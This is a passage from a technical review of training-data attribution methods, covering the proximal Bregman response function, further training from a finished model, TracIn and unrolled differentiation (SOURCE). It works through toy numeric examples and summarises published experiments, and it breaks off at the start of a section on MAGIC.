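Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta$ for every input. The training targets are 10, 10, 10 and 2, and the loss is half the squared error, so the loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 8. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes very small steps. The developer stops at $\theta = 4$, halfway to the mean, and wants to know the effect of removing the example with target 2.

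The mean of the remaining targets is 10. A cold start with the same amount of training as before again covers half the distance to it and stops at 5. A warm start from 4 that runs to convergence ends at 10.

For the PBRF without damping, every divergence is $\frac12(\theta-4)^2$. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

$$(\theta-4)-\tfrac14(\theta-2)=0$$

so $\theta\approx4.67$. In the linearized version, the push from the removed example keeps the strength it had at 4, which gives $(\theta-4)-\frac14(4-2)=0$ and $\theta=4.5$. The second column of results repeats the calculation for a model that had converged at 8:

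| Procedure | Training stopped at 4 | Training converged at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start, same training time | 5 | 10 |
| Warm start to convergence | 10 | 10 |
| PBRF, undamped | 4.67 | 10 |
| Linearized PBRF | 4.5 | 9.5 |

At convergence, only the linearization error is left. The removed example has a leverage of one quarter, so Cook and Weisberg's correction divides the estimated change of 1.5 by three quarters and recovers the true change of 2. For the model that stopped early, the same correction turns 0.5 into 0.67. The correction therefore recovers the PBRF for both models, but it recovers the result of retraining only for the converged one.

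In the first column, the warm start raises the prediction by 6. Training to convergence on all four targets would have raised it by 4 anyway, which is the effect Bae and colleagues object to. Damping alone doesn't remove this effect. With $\lambda=0.25$, the penalised warm start still ends at 8.5, while the PBRF ends at 4.5.

But the nuisance argument doesn't apply to the cold start that stops at 5, because that run had no extra training. It differs from the PBRF because the example's absence affected every step, not just the end of the run. The cold-start answer also depends on a seemingly trivial choice about how to remove the example. If the developer keeps the 2 in the dataset and multiplies its loss by zero, as Nguyen and colleagues do, the remaining loss has the same minimum but only three quarters of the slope, so training is slower and stops at 4.05. The effect of removing the example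 is then 0.05 instead of 1. The PBRF avoids this ambiguity because it is the minimum of an objective, which doesn't depend on training speed.

### The experiments

For each model and dataset, Bae and colleagues trained on all the data and then removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each removal, they ran a cold start, a warm start, a penalised warm start, the PBRF and the linearized PBRF, and computed an influence estimate with LiSSA. The runs that began at the trained weights lasted half as many epochs as the original training. The cold start lasted one and a half times as many, to match the combined length of the original training and one of those runs. It started from the same initial weights as the original training and, for the length of that training, used the same batch order.

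The models were logistic regression, fully connected networks (MLPs), an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs digits, four convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer trained on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The size of each difference is the average distance between the outputs of the two models on the training data. These are the results for some of the settings:

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
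|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.83 | 4.44 | 3.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The models' outputs differ in scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. All five differences vanish in logistic regression. In the other models, the gaps are far larger than the errors. The transformer trained for only ten epochs, and its largest difference is the non-convergence gap. It is also the only model with a sizeable linearization error.

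The near-zero linearization errors are weaker evidence than they look, because removing one example moves both the PBRF and the influence estimate only slightly from the trained model. Their outputs would be similar even if the influence function got the direction of the change wrong. In the one-weight example, the linearization error of 0.17 is small compared with the distance of 5.33 between the warm start and the PBRF, but it is a quarter of the PBRF's response to the removal.

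In a network that hasn't converged, part of the measured warm-start gap may also come from a difference in training time rather than from multiple minima. On the schedule that Bae and colleagues used, the one-weight model would reach 6.46 from a cold start and 5.76 from a warm one, although its loss has a single minimum. The cold start spends three times as long training without the example.

Correlations between predicted and actual effects are a better test, because they depend on the change itself. Bae and colleagues compared the change in test loss that influence functions predicted with the change that each procedure produced. For logistic regression, the correlation with retraining was 0.999. The networks below trained on a tenth of MNIST, and each row gives the Pearson correlation of the influence estimates with one procedure:

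| Compared with | MLP | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBRF | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Warm start | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Cold start | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

On every network, influence functions match the PBRF well but do not match retraining. The individual retraining correlations mean little, because with 20 removals two unrelated sets of numbers can easily have a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. The MLP's correlation of −0.55 comes with a rank correlation of 0.01, which suggests that one or two extreme examples produced it, and an appendix gives −0.10 for what seems to be the same experiment. The agreement with the PBRF is too strong and consistent to be chance, although for LeNet, where the rank correlation is only 0.52, it seems to rest on a few examples with large effects.

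Noise complicates the comparison with retraining. Each removal had one cold-start run, and the effect of one example is usually much smaller than the variation between runs. Reusing the initial weights and batch order helps, but small differences can still grow over a long run. The PBRF runs start at the trained weights and stay near them, so they can diverge much less. We can't tell from a low correlation with cold-start retraining how much of the mismatch comes from a different target and how much from retraining noise.

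Bae and colleagues also tested how much of the mismatch with the warm start comes from extra training. They continued training from the trained weights twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. On four datasets, the Pearson correlation of influence estimates was 0.05 to 0.44 with the ordinary warm start and 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference. These estimates used the Hessian itself, and their correlations with the PBRF were 0.85 to 0.98. Subtracting the effect of extra training therefore removes much of the disagreement without changing the training loss. In the one-weight example, continuing for half the original training time gives 5.17 with the 2 and 5.76 without it. Adding the difference to 4 gives 4.59, close to the PBRF.

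### What makes the differences larger or smaller

Bae and colleagues trained the MLP on a tenth of MNIST and varied one setting at a time. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced all five differences, because it brings the training loss closer to being strictly convex. This fits the higher correlations that Basu and colleagues often found with weight decay.

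Widening the network from 16 to 8,192 units per layer reduced the linearization error. Very wide networks behave almost linearly as their weights change during training, so a linear approximation is more accurate for them. Depth had no strong effect on any of the differences, whereas Basu and colleagues had found that agreement with retraining fell as networks got deeper.

A larger damping constant makes the equations easier to solve and keeps the response close to the trained weights, so both errors shrink. But the stronger penalty also moves the response further from an ordinary warm start, which widens the proximity gap. If a developer raises the damping until the estimates look stable, the estimates become more accurate, but for a target that is further from retraining.

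Removing more data sharply increased the linearization error and also increased the warm-start gap. Removing a larger group changes the objective more, so the slope at the starting point is a worse guide to where the response ends. It also changes the shape of the loss, which makes a cold start more likely to end somewhere different from a warm start.

Choi and colleagues measured the linearization error for groups by computing the PBRF itself for 100 random groups per setting. They report $R^2$, which is 1 only if the predicted changes match the actual ones in size as well as order. In one setting they removed 30% of the training data for a logistic regression that distinguishes dogs from fish, and in another they removed 1% of CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-9. Influence functions already ranked the groups accurately, so most of the remaining error was in the size of the predictions.

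The linear formula is inaccurate because it divides by the curvature of the full dataset, including the part contributed by the removed examples. In the one-weight example, using a curvature of three quarters instead of 1 changes the estimate from 4.5 to 4.67. Choi and colleagues use the group's curvature to rescale its influence estimate by a single factor. This improved on plain influence functions and gave a median $R^2$ of 0.89 for the logistic regression and 0.97 for the ResNet-9. Splitting each group into two clusters and rescaling each cluster's contribution separately raised the medians to 0.95 and 0.98. So corrected influence estimates can follow the PBRF even for fairly large groups, at least in these models, but these results don't measure how well the estimates or the PBRF predict retraining without the group.

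### A target shaped to fit the method

Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF by working backwards from the influence formula, so the two agree partly by construction. The target includes the penalty because implementations use damping, and the frozen predictions because implementations evaluate the formula at weights that haven't converged. One could defend almost any estimator this way, by defining its target as whatever it computes.

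Bae and colleagues defend the PBRF mainly as a standard for checking estimators. Someone who wants to improve one part of an influence function, such as its linear solver, needs to know the correct output. Retraining can't provide this because the three gaps hide any improvement. Counting how many corrupted examples a method finds gives only indirect evidence. Earlier tests tried to shrink the gaps with strong weight decay or by training to convergence, but developers don't usually train networks in either way. The PBRF needs no such changes, and ordinary gradient descent can compute it without inverting a matrix or linearizing. An estimator can therefore fail to match it, as the results for LeNet and the transformer show.

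The standard has already been useful. Koh and Liang had found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradient, another iterative solver. Bae and colleagues found that the difference arose because the software used different damping constants for the two algorithms. The solvers had been approximating different targets, and neither was inherently better. Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to check a much faster approximation of the curvature before applying it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the PBRF to a different intervention, adding or deleting a connection in a graph.

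This reply shows that the PBRF is a good standard for judging estimators, but it doesn't settle whether the PBRF is worth estimating. Bae and colleagues also argue that the usual applications don't depend on exact retraining, and they show that both the PBRF and influence functions help find mislabelled examples. That result supports using the scores for that task, but not interpreting them as the effect of never having trained on an example.

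The forum post *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* describes the PBRF as an answer to a related question that happens to take much less compute. The post draws on conversations with Roger Grosse, one of the PBRF's inventors. A commenter makes the objection more specific, arguing that learning an example and later learning to get it wrong is not the same as never having learned from it. The two-weight model is an extreme case, since a model that never saw example 2 predicts 0 and the PBRF predicts 2.

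The damping constant is another weakness, because it is part of the target's definition but developers tend to choose it for numerical convenience. Dixon and colleagues note that with very large damping, influence reduces to plain similarity between gradients. Two developers who use different constants are therefore estimating different things and may rank the same examples differently. According to the forum post, Grosse has found that the exact value makes little difference to the results. That is some reassurance for values in the usual range, but the remark is informal and doesn't remove the need to report the constant with the scores.

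Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of weights that together carry out a computation) or a global rearrangement of the network's internal representations. They tested how well the estimates match the PBRF, but they acknowledge that they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand.

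## Further training from the finished model

The PBRF isolates one example's effect with a specially built objective. A more ordinary way is to continue normal training from the finished model twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and compare the results. Bae and colleagues used this comparison as a check, and later researchers made it the target. It needs no new loss function, but someone has to decide how long to continue training.

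### A nearby solution that training may not reach

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence estimates. The first three are that the loss is convex, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the path taken by training doesn't matter. The fourth, specific to methods that do follow the path, is that each step's contribution can be added up. Schioppa and colleagues found ways around these four but not around the fifth, which is that the model's final parameters change roughly in proportion to the change in an example's weight.

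Convexity turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose only that the Hessian at the trained weights $\hat\theta$ has an inverse, and give example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. Schioppa and colleagues prove that there is then exactly one point $\theta_\varepsilon$ near $\hat\theta$ where the reweighted loss has the same gradient that the original loss had at $\hat\theta$:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=\nabla R(\hat\theta)$$

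As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, this point moves at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, which is the classical influence function. If $\hat\theta$ is a stationary point, meaning that the gradient there is zero, then $\theta_\varepsilon$ is a stationary point of the reweighted loss. If training stopped early, the condition holds the leftover gradient constant, so the shift excludes the effect of training longer. (For a model whose outputs are linear in its weights, the condition defines the same point as the PBRF without damping.)

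The theorem guarantees that a nearby solution exists, but not that training on the reweighted loss would reach it. Training from new initial weights could end somewhere else.

The assumption about the inverse is also hard to satisfy. In the ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the most negative curvature was about $-5$, while the weight penalty was around 0.0001, so damping would have to exceed about 5 to make every curvature positive. They let the weights move only in the directions with the largest curvatures, positive or negative, and held them fixed in all others. This makes the calculation stable, but like damping it changes the target, because it rules out movement in the flat directions, where an example might move the weights most easily.

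### How a change carries forward

TracIn, a popular attribution method, avoids the Hessian by following the training path. At each saved checkpoint, it multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient. It then sums the results across checkpoints. The dot product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case a step on one example also lowers the loss on the other.

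Schioppa and colleagues show that this sum leaves something out. Let $s_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change with the weight of example $z$. Differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

$$s_{t+1}=s_t-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)-\eta_t H_t\,s_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ the Hessian of the batch loss. TracIn keeps the middle term, the direct push from the example, and drops the last. The last term is there because a model that has already moved sees different gradients at every later step.

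The omission can be large. Suppose an example pushes the parameters once, and training then continues for 50 steps without it at a learning rate of 0.1. Each step shrinks the displacement by a tenth in a direction with curvature 1, so only about 0.5% of it remains. In a direction with curvature $-1$, it grows by a tenth at each step and ends up 117 times as large. TracIn would count the push at its original size in both directions.

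This growth is what threatens the fifth assumption. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between the weights of the reweighted run and those of the original run. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance is at most

$$C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big)$$

$C$ bounds how strongly the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ bounds how fast the loss and its gradient change as the weights move. The bound on the separation between runs grows exponentially with the amount of training. For any fixed amount of training, it still shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the exponential growth alone doesn't invalidate a first-order estimate. But removing an example is a change of fixed size, and after enough training even a small initial difference may grow too large for a linear approximation. Because this is only an upper bound, the runs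 may separate more slowly.

Schioppa and colleagues continued training from an intermediate checkpoint with and without extra weight on 16 training examples, keeping the batches and all other random choices the same. They did this for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a pretrained language model, on classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2). The distance between the two runs grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the fitted rate of the slower phase depended on $\varepsilon$. It would not in a linear system, so this dependence is a further sign that the first-order description was breaking down.

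Exponential growth may not be universal. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) perturbed the weights of small ResNets on CIFAR-10 once, then trained the original and perturbed copies identically. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Kwok and colleagues applied a single perturbation instead of a push at every step, let the learning rate fall during training, and measured growth over training time instead of against the summed learning rate.

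Their other results are encouraging for anyone who starts from a finished model. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make two runs end in different basins (separate low regions of the loss). The same kind of perturbation had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large perturbations separated the runs. Fine-tuned language models were less predictable, and on some tasks BERT was more sensitive to perturbations after longer pretraining.

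### The fading experiment

Schioppa and colleagues then tested how long influence scores remain accurate. Starting from a checkpoint, they computed the influence of 32 training examples on the losses of 16 test examples. They continued training from the checkpoint with the ordinary loss, then did so once more for each training example with that example's weight reduced, again using the same batches. At every step, they compared the 512 differences in test loss, one for each pair of training and test examples, with the 512 scores. They repeated the procedure nine times with new selections of examples.

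For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high. TracIn peaked at about 0.3 and declined more slowly. Starting from a later BERT checkpoint made no qualitative difference, and computing TracIn from three checkpoints instead of one didn't help. The correlation faded more slowly when BERT was fine-tuned with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps using a running record of past gradients.

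The choice of solver could have hidden the early success. With conjugate gradient, which assumes all curvatures are positive, the correlation for Hessian-based influence stayed around zero throughout. Schioppa and colleagues had to switch to conjugate residual, a related algorithm that doesn't need this assumption.

They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is therefore a mistake. They also correct wrong predictions by briefly fine-tuning the model on influential examples.

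The evidence of fading is convincing for the intervention tested, but that intervention was much stronger than removing an example. It subtracted one hundredth of the example's loss at every step. In an average over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, each image has a weight of 1/50,000, so subtracting 1/100 is about 500 times as strong as removing the image. In effect, the model was being trained to get the example wrong. A gentler change should stay in the linear range for longer, although its effect would be harder to detect. Each comparison also used a single pair of runs, so the scores had to predict chance effects amplified along one particular training path. The fading might be slower for an average over many paths.

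The conclusion about retraining is stronger than the evidence supports. Vary and colleagues' LDS of 0.46 on GPT-2 shows that influence scores can partly predict the result of repeating a whole fine-tuning run, at least when the groups of examples are large and the results are averaged over seeds.

### Who can run which experiment

Which experiments someone can run depends on what they have access to. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, and assume the training data is available at each of them:

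| Access | What one can do | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Retrain on different subsets | The training algorithm |
| Checkpoints and training details | Trace examples through the recorded run | The path that training took |
| Final model only | Perturb or further train the finished weights | The finished model |

Developers who have the training code but can't afford to run it again are also in the final-model-only setting. Wei and colleagues found no way to "go back in time" from the final weights to an example's contribution, so they measure sensitivity at those weights instead.

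Many outsiders don't have the model's weights. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) consider people who know a commercial model's general architecture, can only query it, or know nothing about it. They train a substitute model on the same data and compute the scores on that. For a ResNet-9 trained to tell cats from dogs, scores from a substitute with the same design reached an LDS of 0.32, and scores from one with a quarter of the parameters reached 0.28. Scores from a ResNet-18, whose design differs more, reached only 0.10. Training the substitute to imitate the target model's outputs made little difference.

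But Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS can't show whether the scores explain one particular trained model. A good substitute model can therefore help an outsider estimate what the data does in general, but the outsider can't determine the deployed model's sensitivity without its weights.

### The adjusted and averaged score

Let $\Delta(S,\xi)$ be the change in the weights after further training on dataset $S$, with $\xi$ now standing for the random choices in the further training alone. Wei and colleagues define the sensitivity of the measured output $f$ to example $z$ as

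$$a(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[f\big(\hat\theta+\Delta(S\setminus\{z\},\xi)\big)-f\big(\hat\theta+\Delta(S,\xi)\big)\Big]$$

Subtracting the second term removes the effect of training for longer. In the one-number example, the warm start's change of 6 becomes an adjusted effect of 2.

Averaging over $\xi$ removes the effect of batch order. Unlike averaging over retrained models, it keeps the starting point fixed, so the score still describes one particular model.

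The score also has the same main limitation as other local responses. In the two-weight model, the sensitivity to example 2 is zero no matter how long further training lasts. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example.

### Gradient similarity and influence as approximations

If further training is short, the weights move only a little, and a Taylor expansion can replace the training run. Wei and colleagues use this expansion to derive two families of attribution methods from the same target.

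Start with the slope of the loss alone, plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to keep the movement small. On all the data, the best movement is $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla R(\hat\theta)$. Leaving out $z$ removes $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ from the gradient, so the two movements differ by $\frac{1}{n\lambda}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying by the gradient of the output gives

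$$a(z)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n\lambda}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is gradient similarity, the dot product that TracIn computes at a single checkpoint. The overall training gradient cancels in the subtraction, so the derivation doesn't require the model to have converged.

Adding the curvature of the loss to the expansion gives a damped influence function, but with an extra term:

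$$\Delta(S\setminus\{z\})-\Delta(S)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\Big(\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta(S)\Big)$$

The second term in the large brackets corrects the example's gradient for the distance the model would move anyway. It is zero if the model has converged. Existing methods leave it out, and so do Wei and colleagues in their experiments.

The extra term can greatly change the estimate for a model that stopped training early. In the one-number example, the standard formula gives an effect of 0.5 because the example's gradient is 2 at the current prediction of 4. Further training on all the data would take the prediction to 8, where the gradient is 6. Adding the term raises the estimate to 1.5, much closer to the true adjusted effect of 2. The standard formula is the right first-order estimate for the PBRF, which prevents the leftover training gradient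 from moving the model. Further training follows that gradient, so the two local responses are different targets when the model has not converged.

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, connect the two families through the number of steps. They start from a converged model, reweight one example slightly and take $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. To first order, the resulting movement is proportional to the example's gradient multiplied by

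$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^t$$

With one step, this is just $\eta$, which gives gradient similarity. With many steps it approaches $H^{-1}$, which gives the influence function, provided that damping has made every curvature positive and the learning rate is small enough. The multiplier in a direction with curvature $h$ is $(1-(1-\eta h)^T)/h$. These are its values for two directions when the learning rate is 0.1:

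| Steps | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 63 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 100 |

The two directions have equal weight after one step, but after a thousand steps the flat direction has 63 times the weight of the other. Longer training therefore changes which examples matter most, as well as making their effects larger.

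This helps explain why Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the rankings of examples after one step and after full re-optimisation. The rankings after one step and after five steps had a rank correlation of 0.96 on their logistic regression and 0.97 on a small convolutional network. The ranking after five steps therefore still reflects gradient similarity almost entirely, and the order of the examples changes somewhere between five steps and full re-optimisation.

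### How well the approximations work

Wei and colleagues tested eight gradient-based methods against further training. The four tabular datasets covered the strength of concrete, the energy efficiency of buildings, credit risk and income in US census data. They also used images and text:

| Data | Model | Original training | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, Energy | Small network | 1,000 epochs | 500 epochs |
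| FICO (credit) | Small network | 1,000 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Folktables (income) | Small network | 100 epochs | 25 epochs |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 50 epochs | 10 epochs |
| SST-2 | BERT | 19 epochs | 1 epoch |

Further training used a tenth of the original learning rate. The experiments left out 100 training examples, one at a time, on each tabular dataset and 50 on each of the other two datasets, with 100 random seeds for every case. Removing an example meant subtracting $1/n$ of its loss from every batch, which matches its real weight in the data. The measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

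They also had to change the adjustment because subtracting the run on all the data left an offset on Folktables and SST-2 that varied from epoch to epoch. For the main results, they instead subtracted the average over all the runs with one example left out. The resulting scores always average zero, so they show which of the tested examples matter more than the others but not whether removing a typical one would help or harm.

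Gradient similarity generally started with some of the highest agreement of any method, but its agreement declined as further training continued. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA were steadier and sometimes improved with more training, but they never matched gradient similarity's early peak within the lengths tested. This is roughly consistent with the table of multipliers, since the first steps treat all directions alike and curvature matters only later. Wei and colleagues also found that agreement rose with the damping constant, which fits the same explanation because heavy damping turns an influence function into gradient similarity.

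DataInf, a faster influence method designed for fine-tuned models, gave almost the same results as gradient similarity. Their cosine similarity was typically above 0.95, so DataInf's curvature correction seems to have had very little effect here.

On CIFAR-10 and SST-2, every method agreed poorly with further training. The SST-2 scores were nearly all close to zero, apart from one or two examples, and the same two training phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", were the most influential for almost every test sentence. This leaves a gradient method little to predict except which examples stand out, and the methods struggled even with that. The poor results on the two larger models are a serious limitation, because people who download models are much more likely to want attributions for models like these than for a small network trained on concrete data.

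Averaging the results of further training over more seeds brought them closer to those of the gradient methods in every setting, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 seeds. So some of the disagreement between a single run and the gradient methods is noise, as the fading experiment also suggests. The BERT runs alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours for 50 training examples, so further training is useful for testing methods that need less compute but impractical for scoring a dataset.

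On the two regression datasets, Wei and colleagues also compared the gradient methods with retraining from scratch and found almost no agreement. The gradient scores matched further training much better, so they were measuring a property of the finished model that retraining doesn't measure. After one epoch, the scores from further training also separated deliberately mislabelled examples from correct ones almost perfectly on SST-2, but only moderately on FICO and weakly on Folktables.

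### How much is the right amount?

Wei and colleagues leave open how long the further training should run. An example's effect may be too small to measure if the training is too short, and the result may no longer describe the model being studied if it is too long. In the one-number example, the adjusted effect is 0.59 after half the original training time, 1 after the full time and 2 at convergence, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of these values.

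They suggest that the accuracy of the Taylor expansions may be a partial guide to when to stop further training. Stopping when the gradient methods no longer predict its effects would keep the measurement local, but it is open to the same objection as the PBRF, that researchers have chosen the target to suit the methods.

A fixed number of steps isn't equally local for every model either. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) slightly perturbed checkpoints of a language model with 77 million parameters and continued training on identical batches. After 200 steps from the step-2,000 checkpoint, the difference between the two runs' updates was 96% of the size of an update, compared with 4% from the step-4,000 checkpoint. After 1,000 steps, the runs from the earlier checkpoint disagreed on the most likely next token about 27% of the time, compared with 1%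 to 1.5% for the later one. The average loss barely differed in either case, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice that the comparison had stopped being local.

Liu and colleagues also perturbed Adam's running averages of past gradients instead of the weights, and the runs separated about as much. Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights without these averages, so they can't exactly continue the original run. The optimiser's state is therefore another condition to report, along with the learning rate and number of steps.

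More steps can also bring a local response closer to retraining. On a small network for handwritten digits, Ma and Nyarko simulated the effect of reweighting each example for different numbers of steps and compared the scores with models retrained from scratch. Agreement rose sharply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off, with a slight decline at the largest learning rate. The LDS reached about 0.49, but the correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only about 0.02. The extra steps therefore help predict the effect of large random changes to the data, but are almost no help in predicting the effect of removing a single example.

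The length of further training should probably depend on the decision being made. A developer who plans 200 more steps should compare the model with and without the example after 200 steps, using the planned learning rate and optimiser. Past contribution is a poor substitute for this comparison because, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues, the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next. Without such a plan, it is safer to report scores at several lengths, because a ranking at 10 steps may not hold at 1,000.

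## Retraining one particular run, and averaging over many

Further training and same-run retraining both describe one particular model. Further training begins after the original run has ended, while same-run retraining, which measures $\tau(z,\xi)$ with $\xi$ held fixed, starts from scratch. Same-run retraining shows what this model would have been without the example, whereas the average $\bar\tau(z)$ shows what a newly trained model would be like without it.

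Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two questions by splitting the error of a prediction. Let $f_\xi$ be the output of a model trained on a changed dataset with random choices $\xi$, and let $\hat f$ be a method's prediction of that output. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(\hat f-f_\xi)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}_\xi f_\xi\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f_\xi-\mathbb{E}_\xi f_\xi)^2\big]$$

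The first term is the reducible error, which is zero if the method predicts the average output exactly. The second is the irreducible error, which comes from variation between runs on the same data, so no attribution method can lower it. Holding $\xi$ fixed makes the second term zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible. A perfect method for single runs would also solve the averaging problem, because one could apply it to many runs and average the results, but a perfect method for the average would not necessarily predict single runs.

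Fixing the run also removes most of the noise that usually hides the effect of a single example. The remaining noise comes from rounding and small variations in the order of GPU calculations. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this to be a minor source of error in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* However, a measurable effect may still be specific to that run. Leaving out an example changes all the later steps, and with different batches the same change could have pushed the output the other way.

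### Differentiating through training

Same-run retraining takes a complete run for every example or group. Unrolled differentiation estimates its result from the original run alone, by applying the chain rule to each training step. It uses the recursion that exposed what TracIn leaves out, which tracks $s_t$, the rate at which the weights change with the weight of example $z$. Here the recursion starts from the initial weights, where $s_0=0$. For gradient descent with batches of size $B$,

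$$s_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,s_t-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch at step $t$ contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the final weights is $-s_T$.

The calculation can run forward or backward through training. The forward calculation tracks $s_t$ during training and gives the effect of one example on every possible output. The backward calculation starts from the gradient of a single output and works back to the first step, which gives the effect of every example on that output.

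In the model with one weight and targets 10, 10, 10 and 2, the prediction starts at 0 and training stops when it reaches 4. The example with target 2 pulls the prediction up until it reaches 2 and down after that, and the two pulls nearly cancel. Unrolled differentiation predicts that giving this example zero weight raises the final prediction by 0.057, and retraining without the example raises it by 0.054. The influence function predicted a rise of 0.5, because it uses only the downward pull at the end.

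Even so, an exact derivative is still only a slope, and in the two-weight model it is a poor guide to removal. These are the results for gradient descent on the summed loss with a learning rate of 0.01:

| Training steps | Test prediction | Effect of removing example 2 | Estimate from the exact derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.48 |
| 500 | 1.85 | −1.85 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | −1.98 | −0.03 |

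The estimate gets worse with more training because any positive weight on example 2 eventually takes $b$ to 2, while a weight of zero leaves it at 0. Differentiating through the whole run therefore accounts for the history of training but doesn't remove the linearization error.

### SOURCE

A backward pass needs the weights from every step, which is too much to store for a long run. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced SOURCE, an approximation that needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments). It divides training into segments and treats the learning rate, the average curvature and the example's average gradient as constant within each one. For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, two factors then describe what happens in a direction with curvature $\sigma$:

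$$e^{-\eta K\sigma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

The first is the fraction of any earlier displacement that survives the segment. It is close to 0 in directions of high curvature, where training quickly undoes the displacement, and close to 1 in flat directions. The second converts the example's average gradient into new movement during the segment. SOURCE multiplies each segment's new movement by the surviving fractions of all later segments, adds up the results and divides by the number of examples. In the one-weight model, it estimates the effect of removing the 2 as 0.029 with one segment and 0.050 with two. The exact derivative is 0.057.

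The second factor is nearly the same as the multiplier that Ma and Nyarko derived for a limited number of further training steps. The two targets differ in the gradients that go into this factor. Gradients from the finished model give a local response, while gradients averaged over the run give an estimate of retraining from scratch.

The factor also behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, so SOURCE with a single segment is roughly a damped influence function with averaged gradients and curvature. The damping therefore depends on the length of training. For example, a learning rate of 0.1 over 1,000 steps gives a damping of 0.01.

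SOURCE's target lies between one run and the full average, because it fixes the initial weights but averages over the order of the batches. It therefore doesn't require a record of the steps at which the model saw an example. It can also trace an example's effect through several stages of training, such as pretraining and then fine-tuning, by multiplying the change in the weights from the first stage by the fraction that survives the second. An influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final weights are optimal for both stages, which is false if fine-tuning has made the model forget some of the earlier data. In retraining tests on regression, image and text tasks, Bae and colleagues found SOURCE more accurate than existing methods, with clear advantages for models that had not converged or had trained in stages.

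### MAGIC

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. For one output, the procedure is as follows:

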